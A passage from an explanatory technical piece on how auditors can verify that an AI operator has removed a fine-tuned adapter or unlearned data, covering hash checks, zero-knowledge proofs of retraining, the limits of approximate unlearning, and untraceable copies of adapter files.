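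A harder gap to close is that existing proofs of unlearning don't show that the updated model is the one users reach, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). An operator could show the auditor clean files and serve users different ones. Liang and colleagues describe systems that prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, but the operator would have to supply a proof for each answer.

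### Why altered weights need a longer proof

When an operator detaches an adapter, the remaining weights should be identical to weights that existed before. An auditor can confirm this by comparing hashes, however long the adapter's training took. If the operator alters the weights instead, the new hash won't match any earlier one, and the auditor has to know how the operator produced the new weights from the old ones.

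If the operator retrained, the proof has to cover every step of the new run. For a large base model, such a proof is far beyond current zero-knowledge systems. An auditor could repeat the run from a replay log instead, but would need the data and similar hardware.

Approximate unlearning takes fewer steps than retraining, so proving that an operator ran them takes less computation. But even a perfect proof that the operator ran a hundred steps of negative preference optimisation doesn't show that they removed a document's influence from the language model. Nobody has proved that such steps do this, so the auditor still has to test the model.

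An adapter shared by many people is an intermediate case. Discarding it needs only the short proof, but its replacement is newly trained, so the auditor must check that the operator left out the withdrawn messages and didn't put the old adapter back under a new name. Comparing the hashes of the old and new adapters catches an unchanged file, but ruling out a slightly altered one takes a proof of the new training run, with batches chosen by public randomness.

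### Copies that no record shows

No record can prove that every copy of an adapter is gone. Copying a file doesn't change it, so an employee could have saved the adapter to a private drive without leaving any trace in the hashes, manifests or deletion log. Searching for the adapter's hash finds only identical files, so it would miss a version that someone had compressed or merged into another model.

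An operator can reduce the risk by storing the adapter only in encrypted form and keeping the key inside trusted hardware. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including ones the operator has forgotten. The auditor must still trust that the hardware never released the key or the decrypted adapter, and that nobody copied the adapter before it was encrypted. Destroying the key also does not affect answers the adapter has already produced, or models trained on those answers.
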